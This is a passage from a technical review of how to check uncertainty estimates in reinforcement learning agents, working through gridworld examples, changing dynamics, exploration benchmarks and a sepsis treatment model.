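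The aleatoric estimate recovers sooner. After 198 visits it is within 5% of the true value, because the variance of the reward is almost the same at a probability of 0.6 as at 0.5. An experimenter who checked only this estimate would conclude that the agent had adapted.

A different switch makes the aleatoric estimate worse. If the probability of reward falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the true variance remains 0.16. But after 100 more visits, 20 of them rewarded, the agent has seen 100 rewards in 200 visits. It estimates the variance at 0.249, almost the maximum, because it treats the change in probability as randomness.

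### The assumption that failed

The agent in the table applied Bayes' rule correctly, but it wrongly assumed that the probability of a reward was fixed. After 198 further visits, it has seen 179 rewards in 298 visits. If one fixed probability had produced them all, the agent would be right to estimate it at 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.028.

The data contain clear evidence against that assumption. The tile paid on 80% of the first 100 visits and 50% of the next 198, a difference of about five standard errors. But the agent has discarded the order of the results. It keeps only the total counts, which are all it needs if the probability is fixed.

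In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for Gaussian processes, a type of Bayesian model for unknown functions. A Gaussian process's posterior variance depends on where the agent collected its data and not on what it observed there, so a surprising result cannot raise it. Iten and colleagues prove a bound on the model's error that has two parts. One is the usual epistemic uncertainty, which is the only part the posterior variance covers. The other grows with how much the dynamics changed while the agent was collecting the data it still uses.

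Even a small suspicion that the dynamics have changed should make the agent much more uncertain. Suppose that, just after the 100 visits, the agent assigns a 10% chance to the experimenter having replaced the tile's probability with one drawn from the flat prior. Its correct standard deviation is then 0.13 instead of 0.040. If it assigns a 1% chance, the correct standard deviation is 0.057.

After the dynamics change, the experimenter should calculate two reference values for the agent's uncertainty, one from a posterior that assumes fixed dynamics and one from a posterior that allows for the change. If the agent's estimate matches the first, the agent has calculated correctly from an assumption that is now false, but if it matches neither, the agent has some other fault.

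### Should uncertainty be higher in a different environment?

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) lists four properties that uncertainty estimates should have. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains in one environment, and it should be greater in environments very different from that one. Choosing actions by sampling from the agent's epistemic uncertainty should lead to faster learning, and to better results in new environments, than sampling from its aleatoric uncertainty.

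They acknowledge a tension between being uncertain in new environments and performing well in them. No agent can do well everywhere, so they suggest that an agent should be more uncertain where it does not generalize.

Suppose an agent has made 2,000 steps onto windy tiles with a 5% chance of wind, and the experimenter then opens a new windy tile. If the agent assumes that all windy tiles have the same chance of wind, its standard deviation for that chance on the new tile is 0.005. If it treats each tile separately, the standard deviation is 0.29. The first assumption works well if the new tile resembles the old ones, but makes the agent badly overconfident if it doesn't. The agent can't tell from its data whether the new tile resembles the old ones, so it is hard to choose the right assumption in advance.

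Charpentier and colleagues tested their four properties on three standard control tasks, none of which is a gridworld: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). They combined DQN, a standard learning method that predicts returns with a neural network, with four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and compares 80 of the resulting predictions
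- an ensemble of 80 networks
- deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network
- posterior networks, which estimate how densely the training data cover the region around a state

Each agent was trained with five random seeds. During training, 20 versions of each agent were saved, and these were tested in altered environments for ten episodes at a time.

In the most extreme environment, the agent saw only random noise instead of the real state. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks distinguished these states from ordinary ones very well, while dropout and the ensemble did so poorly. Charpentier and colleagues also tested milder disturbances of the observed states, the actions and the dynamics, each separately. In CartPole, they changed the dynamics by multiplying quantities such as gravity and pole length by random factors. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks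 consistently became more uncertain as the states were disturbed more. Disturbed actions were the hardest to detect. With disturbed dynamics, every method still earned high rewards when it sampled from its epistemic uncertainty, so higher uncertainty was less clearly needed.

These results are stronger evidence about unfamiliar states than about altered dynamics. The saved agents no longer learned, and each calculated its uncertainty only from the current state and action. If the dynamics change but the agent stays in familiar states, its uncertainty estimates cannot reflect the change. In a gridworld, for example, raising the wind would not change the estimate for any cell.

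The average epistemic uncertainty over an episode could still rise, and an experimenter might mistake this for the agent detecting the change. Suppose the agent that walked the ledge seven times without falling has a separate prior for each tile. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero on the last windy tile and higher everywhere else. Its average epistemic standard deviation over the states it visits is 0.78 with 5% wind and 0.85 with 20% wind. The average rises only because the agent falls earlier and spends less of its time on the last tile. Comparing the estimates cell by cell avoids this mistake.

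The mathematical guarantees for the two better methods also cover less than a gridworld test requires. Charpentier and colleagues prove that these methods become very uncertain about states with extremely large numerical values. An unvisited cell in the middle of a grid has coordinates between those of familiar cells, so this guarantee does not apply to it.

### Forgetting old observations

One remedy is to give old observations less weight. If the agent multiplies all its counts for a tile by 0.99 before adding each new result, the total count levels off at 100, however many visits the agent makes.

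| Weighting of old counts | Lowest standard deviation on an unchanged 80% tile | Further visits before the estimate falls to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| full weight, 100 visits before the switch | approaches 0 | 198 |
| full weight, 10,000 visits before the switch | approaches 0 | about 20,000 |
| multiplied by 0.99 at each visit | 0.040 | about 108 |
| multiplied by 0.9 at each visit | 0.12 | about 9 |

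With discounting, the delay no longer depends on how long the agent spent in the old world, but the agent can never become very sure of anything random. After 10,000 visits to an unchanged tile, an agent that weights all its data equally has a standard deviation of 0.004, while one that discounts by 0.99 has a standard deviation ten times as large.

*The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) uses a Beta model with a forgetting factor of this kind and finds the same lower limit on the variance, provided that both outcomes keep occurring. It treats the limit as an advantage because an agent that is never completely sure keeps looking for new information.

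An agent can also discount the counts for every cell at every time step, whether or not it visits the cell. After 500 steps away from the 80% tile, the agent's standard deviation for that tile would be about 0.26, close to the 0.29 it had before the first visit. This makes sense if any cell could change at any time, but the agent then has to keep revisiting cells to keep its uncertainty about them low.

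In *Space-sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to values instead of counts. During training, the method repeatedly picks random states and moves their estimated values slightly towards a fixed baseline, often zero. The estimate for a state the agent no longer visits gradually returns to that baseline. They distinguish having only old information about a state from having none, but their method treats both the same. It also produces no uncertainty estimate, so a value decays without any indication that the agent is uncertain about it.

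Forgetting a value helps only if the baseline is closer to the new true value than the old estimate is. If the wind on the ledge rises from 5% to 20%, the value at the start falls from 4.86 to 2.17, which is closer to the baseline of zero than to the old estimate. If the wind rises only to 10%, the new value is 3.85, and the old estimate is much closer.

In all six changing environments, two standard learning algorithms performed better with the method added. The method also had the best average rank of all those compared, but its lead was not statistically significant. One environment was a gridworld in which the agent had to pick up one of two boxes. The rewards for the boxes were swapped at fixed times, but the transition probabilities stayed the same.

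Iten and colleagues discard old data altogether, either by emptying the agent's memory at regular intervals or by keeping only the most recent episodes. A shorter memory lets the agent adapt faster but gives its model less data to learn from. They tested this on simulated control tasks and a radio-controlled car, whose maximum throttle they gradually reduced from the 14th episode. After 30 episodes, the agent that emptied its memory could still park the car, while one that kept all its data could not. Forgetting improved control, as measured by reward and regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy), but these scores don't measure whether the uncertainty estimates were the right size.

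### Intervals that widen when observations contradict them

An agent can also keep its old data and react only when new results disagree with them. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use the interval models that Badings and colleagues recommend, with a range for each transition probability instead of a prior over it. Each range also has a low and a high "strength", the number of past observations it counts for. A bound changes according to

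new bound = (strength × old bound + k)/(strength + N)

where N is the number of new visits and k is how many of them had the outcome in question. If the new results are consistent with a bound, the formula uses the high strength and the bound moves slowly. If they contradict it, the formula uses the low strength and the bound moves quickly.

Suppose the interval for the probability of a payment runs from 0.75 to 0.85, with strengths of 10 and 40. If the agent then receives eight payments in ten visits, the observed rate lies within the interval, which narrows to between 0.76 and 0.84. If it instead receives five payments in ten visits, the observed rate is below the lower bound. The lower bound then falls to 0.625 and the upper bound only to 0.78, so the interval widens from 0.10 to 0.155.

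This calculation checks each bound separately, as the paper's text describes. The printed formula instead uses the low strength for both bounds whenever the results contradict the relevant bound for any outcome. On a tile with two outcomes, the formula would give an interval from 0.625 to 0.675, narrower than before. An experimenter should check which version a program uses.

Both strengths normally increase with every visit, so the difference between them soon has little effect. Strengths that start at 5 and 10 reach 105 and 110 after 100 visits. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strengths when the environment may change. The agent then adapts faster, but its intervals converge more slowly.

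The caps were tested on two small MDPs whose dynamics changed during learning. In one, the agent had to reach the end of a 30-state chain. Each of its three actions either moved it forward or returned it to the start, and the probabilities of moving forward were 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5. After a set number of episodes, between 100 and 100,000, the probabilities were swapped so that the best action became the worst. Each experiment was repeated 100 times.

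Only the interval method found the best policy both before and after the swap. It was compared with single estimates of each probability and with UCRL2, an established algorithm that uses confidence intervals. Lower caps led to faster recovery. In the other MDP, a betting game, the chance of winning changed from 0.8 to 0.2. Tests on a slippery ten-by-ten grid used only fixed dynamics.

Recovery also depended on how the agent explored. In the main experiment, it took its preferred action 80% of the time and one of the others the rest of the time. Suilen and colleagues found this randomness necessary, especially in the chain. An agent that never tries an action will not discover that the action has improved, whatever rule it uses to update its intervals.

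The method also assumes that the agent knows in advance which moves are impossible and which are certain, and it assigns them probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 instead of intervals. If the experimenter makes a previously certain move slippery, its estimated probability stays at 1 no matter how much data the agent collects.

### Detecting a change

The agent's remaining remedy is to check explicitly for changes and discard the old data when it detects one. Suppose it checks the 80% tile after every 20 visits and raises an alarm if 11 or fewer of those visits produced a reward. If the probability has fallen to 0.5, each check has a 75% chance of detecting the change. If it has fallen only to 0.7, the chance is 11%. The rule also raises a false alarm in 1% of checks on an unchanged tile. With 100 such unchanged tiles, the agent would discard good data from an average of one tile per round of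 checks.

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides software for tests of this kind. It includes three gridworlds whose transition probabilities the experimenter can change once or on a schedule. The software separates detecting a change from learning the new probabilities. The experimenter can tell the agent nothing, tell it that something has changed, or also tell it the size of the change. An experimenter who tells the agent about a change can test how its uncertainty estimates respond without also testing its ability to detect the change.

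Keplinger and colleagues compared the rewards earned by six decision-making algorithms. The algorithms generally earned more when they were notified that the dynamics had changed, but there were exceptions. In a gridworld where the agent crosses a bridge and the transition probabilities kept changing, AlphaZero, which combines search with a neural network, earned an average reward of 0.60 with notification and 1.00 without it. Reward is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent has learned what changed.

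In *Act as You Learn*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already tested an agent that used both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty after a change in dynamics. They trained it in three gridworlds where a move went as intended with probability 0.7, then changed that probability to values between 0.4 and 1. The agent knew that the dynamics had changed but not how. It planned for the worst case until its epistemic uncertainty was close to its level before the change and its aleatoric uncertainty was no higher than before.

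Luo and colleagues warn that copying the old model unchanged would also copy uncertainties that are wrong for the new environment. Their agent kept the old network's general knowledge, but drew new values for the inputs that describe the current environment and learned these from new data.

When the probability fell to 0.4 in a grid with a cliff, the agent's average discounted reward was 0.78. A standard search algorithm scored −0.52 with the old model and 0.63 with the true new probabilities. Since the agent outscored even the search that used the true probabilities, its score must partly reflect more cautious planning. A correct aleatoric estimate would have kept the agent cautious permanently, because moves are more random at 0.4 than at 0.7. The experiment shows that caution helped after the change, but not that either estimate was accurate.

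To score the uncertainty estimates, the experimenter can repeat the switch many times and measure coverage after each further visit. On the tile that changes from 0.8 to 0.5, the 90% interval of an agent that weights all its data equally would typically exclude the true value for about 1,200 visits. With discounting by 0.99, this falls to about 130. The experimenter should also run the test without a switch, where the discounting agent's 90% interval contains the true value about 98% of the time. The discounting that speeds recovery after a switch therefore makes the intervals wider than they need to be when the dynamics are stable.

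## Judging an estimate by how the agent behaves

Many papers use an uncertainty estimate to guide an agent and report how well the agent does, but never compare the estimate with a calculated answer. The reasoning is that an agent that can tell ignorance from noise should explore what it doesn't know, ignore what is random and avoid gambles, so if it does all this, its estimates are probably good.

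Gridworld experiments only partly support judging an uncertainty estimate by how the agent behaves. Good behaviour shows that an estimate is useful for a task, but an agent can also behave well when its estimates are too high or too low.

### Two networks and their quantiles

The estimator that Clements and colleagues proposed starts from a neural network that predicts the quantiles of the return instead of its average. Two such networks, A and B, train on the same targets. A technique that ties each network loosely to its own random weights keeps them from becoming identical, so that they act roughly like two draws from a posterior. For each state and action,

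epistemic variance = ½ × the average of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²

aleatoric variance = the covariance of Aᵢ and Bᵢ

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two networks' predictions for the same quantile. To get the covariance, the program subtracts each network's average from its predictions, multiplies the results pair by pair and averages the products. Spread therefore counts as randomness in the world only if both networks predict it.

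Suppose network A predicts quantiles of 1, 5 and 9, and network B predicts 3, 5 and 7. The epistemic variance is 1.33 and the aleatoric variance is 5.33. A simpler method would use the variance of one network's quantiles as the aleatoric estimate, which gives 10.67 for A and 2.67 for B. The average of these is 6.67, which is 1.33 higher than the 5.33 from the first method.

Clements and colleagues prove that this plain variance is too high on average whenever the possible networks predict distributions of different shapes. Differences in level alone don't inflate it. For example, if each of B's quantiles were A's plus 2, the plain variance and the covariance would be equal.

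However, the plain variance is biased only relative to Clements and colleagues' definition of aleatoric uncertainty. The law of total variance can split the same total in two ways. The split used earlier for the chance tiles takes the variance within each possible MDP and then averages those variances, which is what the plain variance estimates. Clements and colleagues average each quantile over the possible networks and then take the variance of those averages, so disagreement about the distribution's shape counts as epistemic. The next table applies both definitions to an exact Bayesian agent with a flat prior.

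| Tile and data | Average of the variances | Variance of the averaged quantiles | True aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays 80% of the time, no visits | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.16 |
| pays 80% of the time, 4 payments in 5 visits | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.16 |
| always pays, 5 payments in 5 visits | 0.107 | 0.057 | 0 |

The second definition never gives a higher figure than the first. It is more accurate for the tile that always gives a reward and less accurate for the other. With only two networks, the covariance can also be negative, and the program then needs a rule for converting it to a standard deviation.

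### Falls from the ledge

Clements and colleagues tested the estimator on the two-by-five cliff grid. For each action, their agent subtracts λ (lambda) times the aleatoric standard deviation from the predicted average return. It then draws a random number from a bell curve centred on the result, with a variance of β (beta) times the epistemic variance. The agent chooses the action with the highest draw. An action it knows little about will sometimes get the highest draw by chance, and so be tried.

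They counted falls during training for four agents, with 30 random seeds each. An ordinary quantile-learning agent, which explores by making occasional random moves, fell most often. It took the ledge path and also stepped off the edge by accident. An agent with λ at 0 fell only because it took the ledge path. Two cautious agents, with λ at 0.5, learned to take the safe path. The one that used the plain variance took longer to learn this, and the one that used the covariance had the fewest falls.

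The two cautious agents differed only in their aleatoric estimates, so the estimate must have caused the difference in falls. But this grid also favours the lower estimate. The true spread on the safe path is zero, so early disagreement between the networks makes that path look risky, and the covariance removes some of that error. In a grid where the shape of the distribution is more uncertain on the risky path, a lower estimate could instead keep an agent on that path for longer.

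We can learn little about the size of an agent's estimate from the path it finally chose. The average return is 4.8 for the ledge and 4 for the safe path, so with λ at 0.5 a cautious agent prefers the safe path whenever its aleatoric estimate is more than 1.6 higher for the ledge. The correct difference is about 2.80, but an agent that reported a difference of 1.7 or 28 would also take the safe path.

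Varying λ would reveal more. With a correct estimate, the agent should switch from the ledge to the safe path when λ reaches about 0.3. If its estimate were ten times too large, it would switch at about 0.03. In a gridworld, the experimenter can also compare the estimate with 2.80 directly.

The weight on the epistemic estimate, β, can hide errors in the same way. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, Clements and colleagues tried β values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on one game, then used 0.2 for all five. Their agent outperformed the other methods. But multiplying a variance that is five times too large by 0.2 gives the same result as multiplying a correct one by 1, so we can't tell from the scores whether the estimated variance was correct.

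### A reward at the far corner

Other experiments test whether an epistemic estimate makes an agent explore. A common test environment is DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent starts at the top left and drops one row with every move, going either left or right. In the version that Luis and colleagues used, the moves are deterministic. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01 divided by the width of the grid, and the only positive reward, worth 1, is at the bottom right, so the agent has to keep accepting small penalties to reach a reward it has never seen. In a 20-by-20 grid, an agent that moved at random would find it less than once in 500,000 episodes.

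Luis and colleagues gave their agents an optimistic rule. The agent chooses the policy with the highest sum of the estimated value and λ times its epistemic standard deviation, with λ set at 1. They compared three estimates of the epistemic variance:

- the variance of the value across five MDPs sampled from the posterior
- the upper bound from Zhou and colleagues
- their own uncertainty Bellman equation, which is exact under certain assumptions

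A fourth agent used posterior sampling, which means drawing one MDP from the posterior and acting as if it were true.

They ran each method for 1,000 episodes with five random seeds, on grids of several sizes. They measured learning time as the first episode by which the agent had found the reward in at least 10% of its episodes so far. The new equation gave the shortest learning times and the lowest total regret, which here is roughly the number of episodes without the reward. Its advantage in learning time grew with grid size. All three optimistic agents learned faster than the one that used posterior sampling.

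The second test used a row of seven connected rooms, each five by five cells. The agent starts in the middle room, and episodes last 40 steps. Moves go as intended 95% of the time and otherwise take the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The reward is 0.01 where the agent starts, 0.1 in the leftmost room and 1 in the rightmost, so an agent that explores too little will settle for a small reward. Over 5,000 episodes and ten seeds, the new equation again gave the lowest regret.

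### Why the best explorer need not have the best estimate

In the seven rooms, the agent can return to a cell, so the equation isn't exact there and exactness can't explain the ranking. In the earlier mud example, which also had a loop, the equation gave a variance of 0.29 instead of 1.

In contrast, the variance across sampled MDPs is right on average in any grid, apart from a small correction for the number of samples. Yet the agent that used it had much higher regret in the seven rooms than the agents that used either equation. Luis and colleagues attribute this to its larger estimates, which took more episodes to reduce. If the equations gave estimates that were too low there, as they do in the mud, the estimate closest to the correct size on average led to the worst exploration of the three. Noise may also have contributed, since the standard error of a variance from five sampled MDPs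 is about 70% of the variance itself, and this agent did better with more samples.

The weight λ further complicates the comparison. Luis and colleagues varied it on DeepSea and found that regret rose with λ for every optimistic method. Smaller bonuses were therefore generally better, and the new equation by design gives a smaller bonus than the bound does. Their method still did best overall across the values of λ they tried, which suggests that the smaller bonus does not fully explain its advantage.

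They also adjusted the estimate itself by setting a lower limit on the equation's local uncertainty. They used 0 in the seven rooms and −0.05 on DeepSea, because −0.05 improved performance there. The theory allows negative values on DeepSea, where the agent can't return to a cell, but it doesn't give −0.05 as the limit.

All the methods on DeepSea also learned from a posterior that was deliberately too confident. To speed up learning, the researchers counted each observed move as many times as the grid is wide. In a 20-by-20 grid, their prior gives each of the 400 cells a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05. After one real move, the posterior probability that the same move will lead to the same cell should be about 5%. Counting the move 20 times makes it about 50%. This is a reasonable way to learn quickly in a deterministic grid, but exploring well with this posterior does not show that an agent's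 uncertainty matches its data.

The planner also affects how fast an agent learns. The agent that used posterior sampling learned more slowly than the optimistic agents, even though it had the same prior and updated it by the same rule. Given the same data, its beliefs would have been no worse than theirs, but it acted on them differently and so collected different data.

Some changes to an estimate barely affect the agent's behaviour. Luis and colleagues compared three formulas for local uncertainty. The formulas are equal in theory, but they gave slightly different values in practice because the theory's assumptions did not hold. Learning time and regret on DeepSea were similar for all three.

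### Tuning the prior as well

More recent tests on DeepSea have the same difficulty. Ma and Lee used 20 seeds and added a harder version, in which a move to the right can fail and the rewards in both bottom corners are noisy. Their agent weights its epistemic uncertainty more when it is unsure and the estimated reward more when it is confident. One version of the agent solved the harder task in every run, which they had not seen in earlier work.

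For each method, they chose the settings that performed best. The candidate values for the Dirichlet parameter ranged from 1 down to 0.00000001. With 400 possible next cells, an agent that has seen the result of a move once expects the same result next time with a probability of 0.5% if the parameter is 1, and almost 100% if it is 0.00000001. These priors therefore imply very different correct answers for the posterior spread. Choosing between them by performance finds the beliefs that suit the task, which may not be what anyone would have believed beforehand.

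The choice of score can also change which agent looks better. Ma and Lee distinguish regret from sample complexity, which counts the steps on which the agent's policy is worse than the best policy by more than a set margin. Suppose one agent loses 0.01 on each of 10,000 steps and another loses 1 on each of 100 steps. Both have a regret of 100, but with a margin of 0.05, the first has a sample complexity of 0 and the second has one of 100.

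### Random rewards that attract a learner

An agent can also confuse noise with ignorance when it chooses which stored moves to replay during training. A standard method, prioritized replay, picks moves more often when the agent's prediction was further from the outcome. The expected squared error is the square of the error in the agent's predicted average plus the variance of the outcome, so a move with a random reward can keep a high priority after the agent has nothing left to learn from it. If the agent knows a cell's average reward exactly, but the reward has a standard deviation of 2, the squared error will still average about 4. If another cell has a fixed reward and the agent's prediction is off by 1, the squared error is only 1, so the agent will replay that cell less often.

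Exploration research calls this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent that seeks novelty never leaves a television showing random pictures. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, built a gridworld to test it. The agent passes cells with random rewards early in a maze, and a much larger, fixed reward waits at the end. Their method gives each stored move the priority

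½ log(1 + epistemic variance/aleatoric variance)

This priority is the information that one more observation would provide if all the distributions were normal. With an epistemic variance of 1, the priority is 0.35 when the aleatoric variance is also 1, and 0.05 when it is 9. The agent is equally ignorant in both cases but would learn less from the noisier observation.

Maps of the replayed cells showed that, as expected, prioritized replay concentrated on the noisy cells, while the new method favoured cells near the end of the maze. The agent learned fastest with the new method, second fastest with prioritized replay, and slowest when it replayed moves at random. Prioritized replay therefore improved behaviour even though its signal clearly confused noise with ignorance, and an experimenter who compared it only with random replay would have judged it a success.

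The experiment is good evidence for separating the two uncertainties, but weak evidence for any particular estimator. In the gridworld, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues estimated epistemic uncertainty as the inverse of the visit count, rather than with the ensemble of networks they used on Atari games. Visit counts don't reflect how much a cell affects the value, as the chance tiles showed. The formula also depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so the priorities would not change if both variances were ten times too large.

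Their simpler test, a choice between five options with equal average rewards and increasing noise, made better use of a known world. They could calculate the true distance between each estimate and the average reward, so they ran an extra agent that used this distance as its priority. The new method did about as well as that agent. This comparison shows how close the new method's priorities came to ideal ones for the task, which ranking practical methods can't do.

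On the Atari games, prioritizing replay by the epistemic estimate alone worked worse than using the formula, even though the networks were the same, so an estimate can look poor because the agent uses it badly.

### When a useful signal is enough

A researcher who only wants an agent to explore may reply that none of this matters. Filos and colleagues take roughly this position. They call their signal a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and aim to show that it is useful, not that it is better than an ensemble. Their agent has one learned world model and one learned value function. It predicts a state's value several times, each time using the model to look a different number of steps ahead, and the signal is the standard deviation of these predictions.

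In their five-by-five grid, an agent that sought this disagreement reached the corner missing from its training data more often than one that moved at random, and about as often as one guided by an ensemble. An agent that avoided disagreement remained robust when the researchers raised the randomness of the moves from 0.1 to 0.5. They repeated both tests with 100 seeds.

The signal has no natural scale. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step, the value function predicts 0 everywhere, and there is no discounting. Looking up to one step ahead gives predictions of 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation rises to 1.7 when looking up to five steps ahead and 6.1 when looking up to 20, although the agent's knowledge is the same in all three cases. This is tolerable for exploration because the researcher can adjust the weight on the signal until the agent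 explores well.

Exploration also corrects some errors. If an estimate is too high, the agent makes unnecessary visits, and the resulting data usually bring the estimate down. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous, because the agent may never collect the data that would correct it. Ma and Lee prove that this can happen to their own method. They construct a two-option problem with a confidently wrong prior, in which the agent, with high probability, keeps choosing the worse option indefinitely.

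The reply fails when someone uses the number itself. For example, the sepsis program of Festor and colleagues was meant to report its uncertainty alongside its treatment recommendations. A doctor reading that report has no weight to adjust. If it says a predicted outcome is uncertain by 5 percentage points and the correct figure is 20, the doctor will be misled, even if the program ranks the patients correctly from most to least uncertain.

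Safety thresholds have the same problem. The Bayesian agent that took 21 steps onto windy tiles without falling valued the ledge at 5.05, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.84. Suppose a cautious agent takes the ledge only if its value minus 1.64 standard deviations is above 4, the value of the safe path. With the correct standard deviation, the result is 3.67 and the agent stays on the safe path. If its estimate of the standard deviation is half the correct one, the result is 4.36 and it walks along the ledge.

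An optimistic explorer that adds one standard deviation gets 5.89 with the correct figure and 5.47 with the halved one. It takes the ledge either way, so a test of exploration would not detect the error. The experimenter could tune the 1.64 by trial and error, as researchers tune exploration weights, but outside a gridworld each trial would risk the accidents that the threshold is supposed to prevent.

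## Whether gridworld results carry over to larger problems

In problems larger than a small gridworld, the calculations take longer, the data are spread more thinly, and usually nobody knows the true dynamics. If the method uses a neural network, what it learns about one state also changes its estimates for others. Because of these difficulties, passing a test in a small gridworld is only weak evidence that a method will work on larger problems, but failing a fair test there is a serious warning.

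### How the cost of exact answers grows

The work of inverting the transition matrix grows with the cube of the number of states. Going from ten states to 752, the size of the medical problem described below, multiplies the work by about 425,000, but an ordinary computer can still do it in under a second. With a million states, each inversion would take about 10¹⁸ steps, or four months at 100 billion steps per second, and the matrix alone would fill 8 terabytes.

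Valdettaro and Faisal mention that an experimenter can avoid the inversion and its cubic growth in computation by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, with a small loss of accuracy. If each move in a grid can lead to only five cells, one pass over a million states takes about five million steps. With γ at 0.999, about 6,900 passes cut the error a thousandfold. That is about 35 billion steps in total, which takes seconds or minutes. The method is this fast only because most transitions are impossible, so it loses that speed under a prior that allows moves from any state to any other.

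### A table estimated from patient records

Data are often a tighter constraint than computing time. Festor and colleagues and Valdettaro and Faisal both moved from small grids to the larger problem of recommending treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The MDP has 752 states and 25 actions. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) describes how researchers build such a model, following Komorowski and colleagues (2018). The researchers divide intensive-care records into four-hour blocks and group similar sets of measurements into states. The actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

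Choudhary and colleagues used records of about 17,000 patients, and *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) gives a maximum of 18 blocks per patient, so the records contain at most about 306,000 moves between states. The table has 18,800 rows, one for each pair of state and action. If the moves were spread evenly, each row would have about 16 observations for estimating its 752 probabilities. They are far from evenly spread, because in many states doctors seldom or never chose some of the actions.

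Festor and colleagues report only one check of their epistemic estimates on this problem, a plot against the number of visits to each state. States with many visits mostly had low estimates, and high estimates appeared only in states with few. An estimate computed from visit counts alone would pass this check. It is also unclear which visits they counted. Festor and colleagues describe them as visits in the patient records in the text, but as samples from the learned policy in the caption. Visits by the policy may reflect how much the networks trained on a state instead of how many patients had been in it. The results on their first grid could also be explained either way.

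The aleatoric estimates are even less informative here. In Valdettaro and Faisal's version, recovery gives a reward of 1, death gives 0, and γ is 0.999, so the value is close to the probability of survival. That probability almost completely determines the variance of the return (at 80%, the variance is about 0.16), so an aleatoric estimate adds almost nothing to the value estimate.

### A prior under which almost anything could happen

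Valdettaro and Faisal applied their exact Bayesian method to this problem, excluding any action with fewer than five visits in a state. They first used a symmetric Dirichlet prior, which treats all next states alike, and chose the parameter that made the recorded data most probable. This parameter was 0.072, far below the flat prior's 1, but over 752 possible next states it still adds up to 54 imaginary observations. After five real observations, the agent's model assigns about 91% probability to transitions that have not been observed, and after 20 it still assigns more than 70%. Valdettaro and Faisal found that transitions in the agent's model were "essentially random".

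Tuning could only find the best symmetric prior, and no symmetric prior can express that a patient usually moves to a similar state. The resulting error can favour bad treatments. Valdettaro and Faisal describe a very ill patient with two treatment options, one that has rarely worked in many attempts and one that has failed every time in a few attempts. The table gives illustrative numbers for this case, assuming an average survival of 0.8 in the states that neither treatment has led to.

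| | Treatment tried 200 times | Treatment tried 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| average survival after the observed moves | 0.30 | 0 |
| estimate with the symmetric prior | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| estimate allowing only observed outcomes and death | about 0.30 | 0 |

With the symmetric prior, the agent chooses the treatment that killed everyone who received it. Valdettaro and Faisal found this kind of error in one state of the sepsis model.

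They then used the prior in the last row of the table, which allows only the next states in the records plus death, with a parameter of 1 for each. Both the values and the policy changed. This prior is deliberately cautious, so it errs in the other direction. Suppose an action has led to ten different states in 20 visits and never to death. The agent still gives death a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%. If every step of an 18-step episode carried that risk, the prior alone would produce a 45% chance of death over the episode.

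Valdettaro and Faisal defend the cautious prior because it stops an agent from preferring actions just because little is known about them. That is a good reason to use the prior for choosing treatments, but the caution makes the posterior spread harder to interpret as an accurate measure of what the agent doesn't know. An experimenter could compare both priors with the true values in a gridworld, but nobody can do that in this treatment problem. Valdettaro and Faisal leave the choice of prior as an open problem.

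### A gain measured by the model's own posterior

Valdettaro and Faisal also searched for the policy with the highest average value across MDPs drawn from the posterior. They compared it with the policy that would be best if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities, which is how treatments were chosen in the original sepsis work. With the cautious prior, the new policy raised estimated survival by about 2.1% on average across states, and by 17.8% in the state that improved most.

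These figures come from the same posterior that the search was maximizing, so we would expect them to show some gain even if the posterior were wrong about real patients. In the example above, an agent with the symmetric prior would count switching to the always-fatal treatment as a gain of 32 percentage points.

In their five-state synthetic MDPs, Valdettaro and Faisal could also run the competing policies in the true MDP, where the new policy did better when data were scarce. But they had drawn those MDPs from the agent's prior, so gains estimated under the posterior should match real gains on average, which is not guaranteed for patients.

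### Treating the estimated table as the true world

An experimenter can recover an exact check by treating the estimated table as the truth. Choudhary and colleagues published a downloadable version of the sepsis MDP with 716 states. An experimenter can simulate patients from it, give the data to an agent, and calculate the correct values as in a gridworld. An agent that chooses treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.78, and the best policy reaches 0.88. Because this gap is only ten percentage points, an epistemic estimate that is wrong by five points could easily mislead someone choosing between two policies.

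Choudhary and colleagues raised the minimum number of visits for an action from 5 to 20 to make the probabilities more accurate, but a probability of 50% estimated from 20 visits still has a standard error of 11 percentage points. This error doesn't affect a test inside the model, but it is one reason to heed their warning against drawing medical conclusions from the model.

*Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses the published sepsis table in this way to test estimates of a policy's value from data that another policy collected. The prior comes from a separately invented treatment process with 48 living states, not from altered copies of the table. The test is harder and more realistic because the test world doesn't come from the agent's own prior. The paper describes the evaluation as semi-synthetic, not as a test of whether treatments work.

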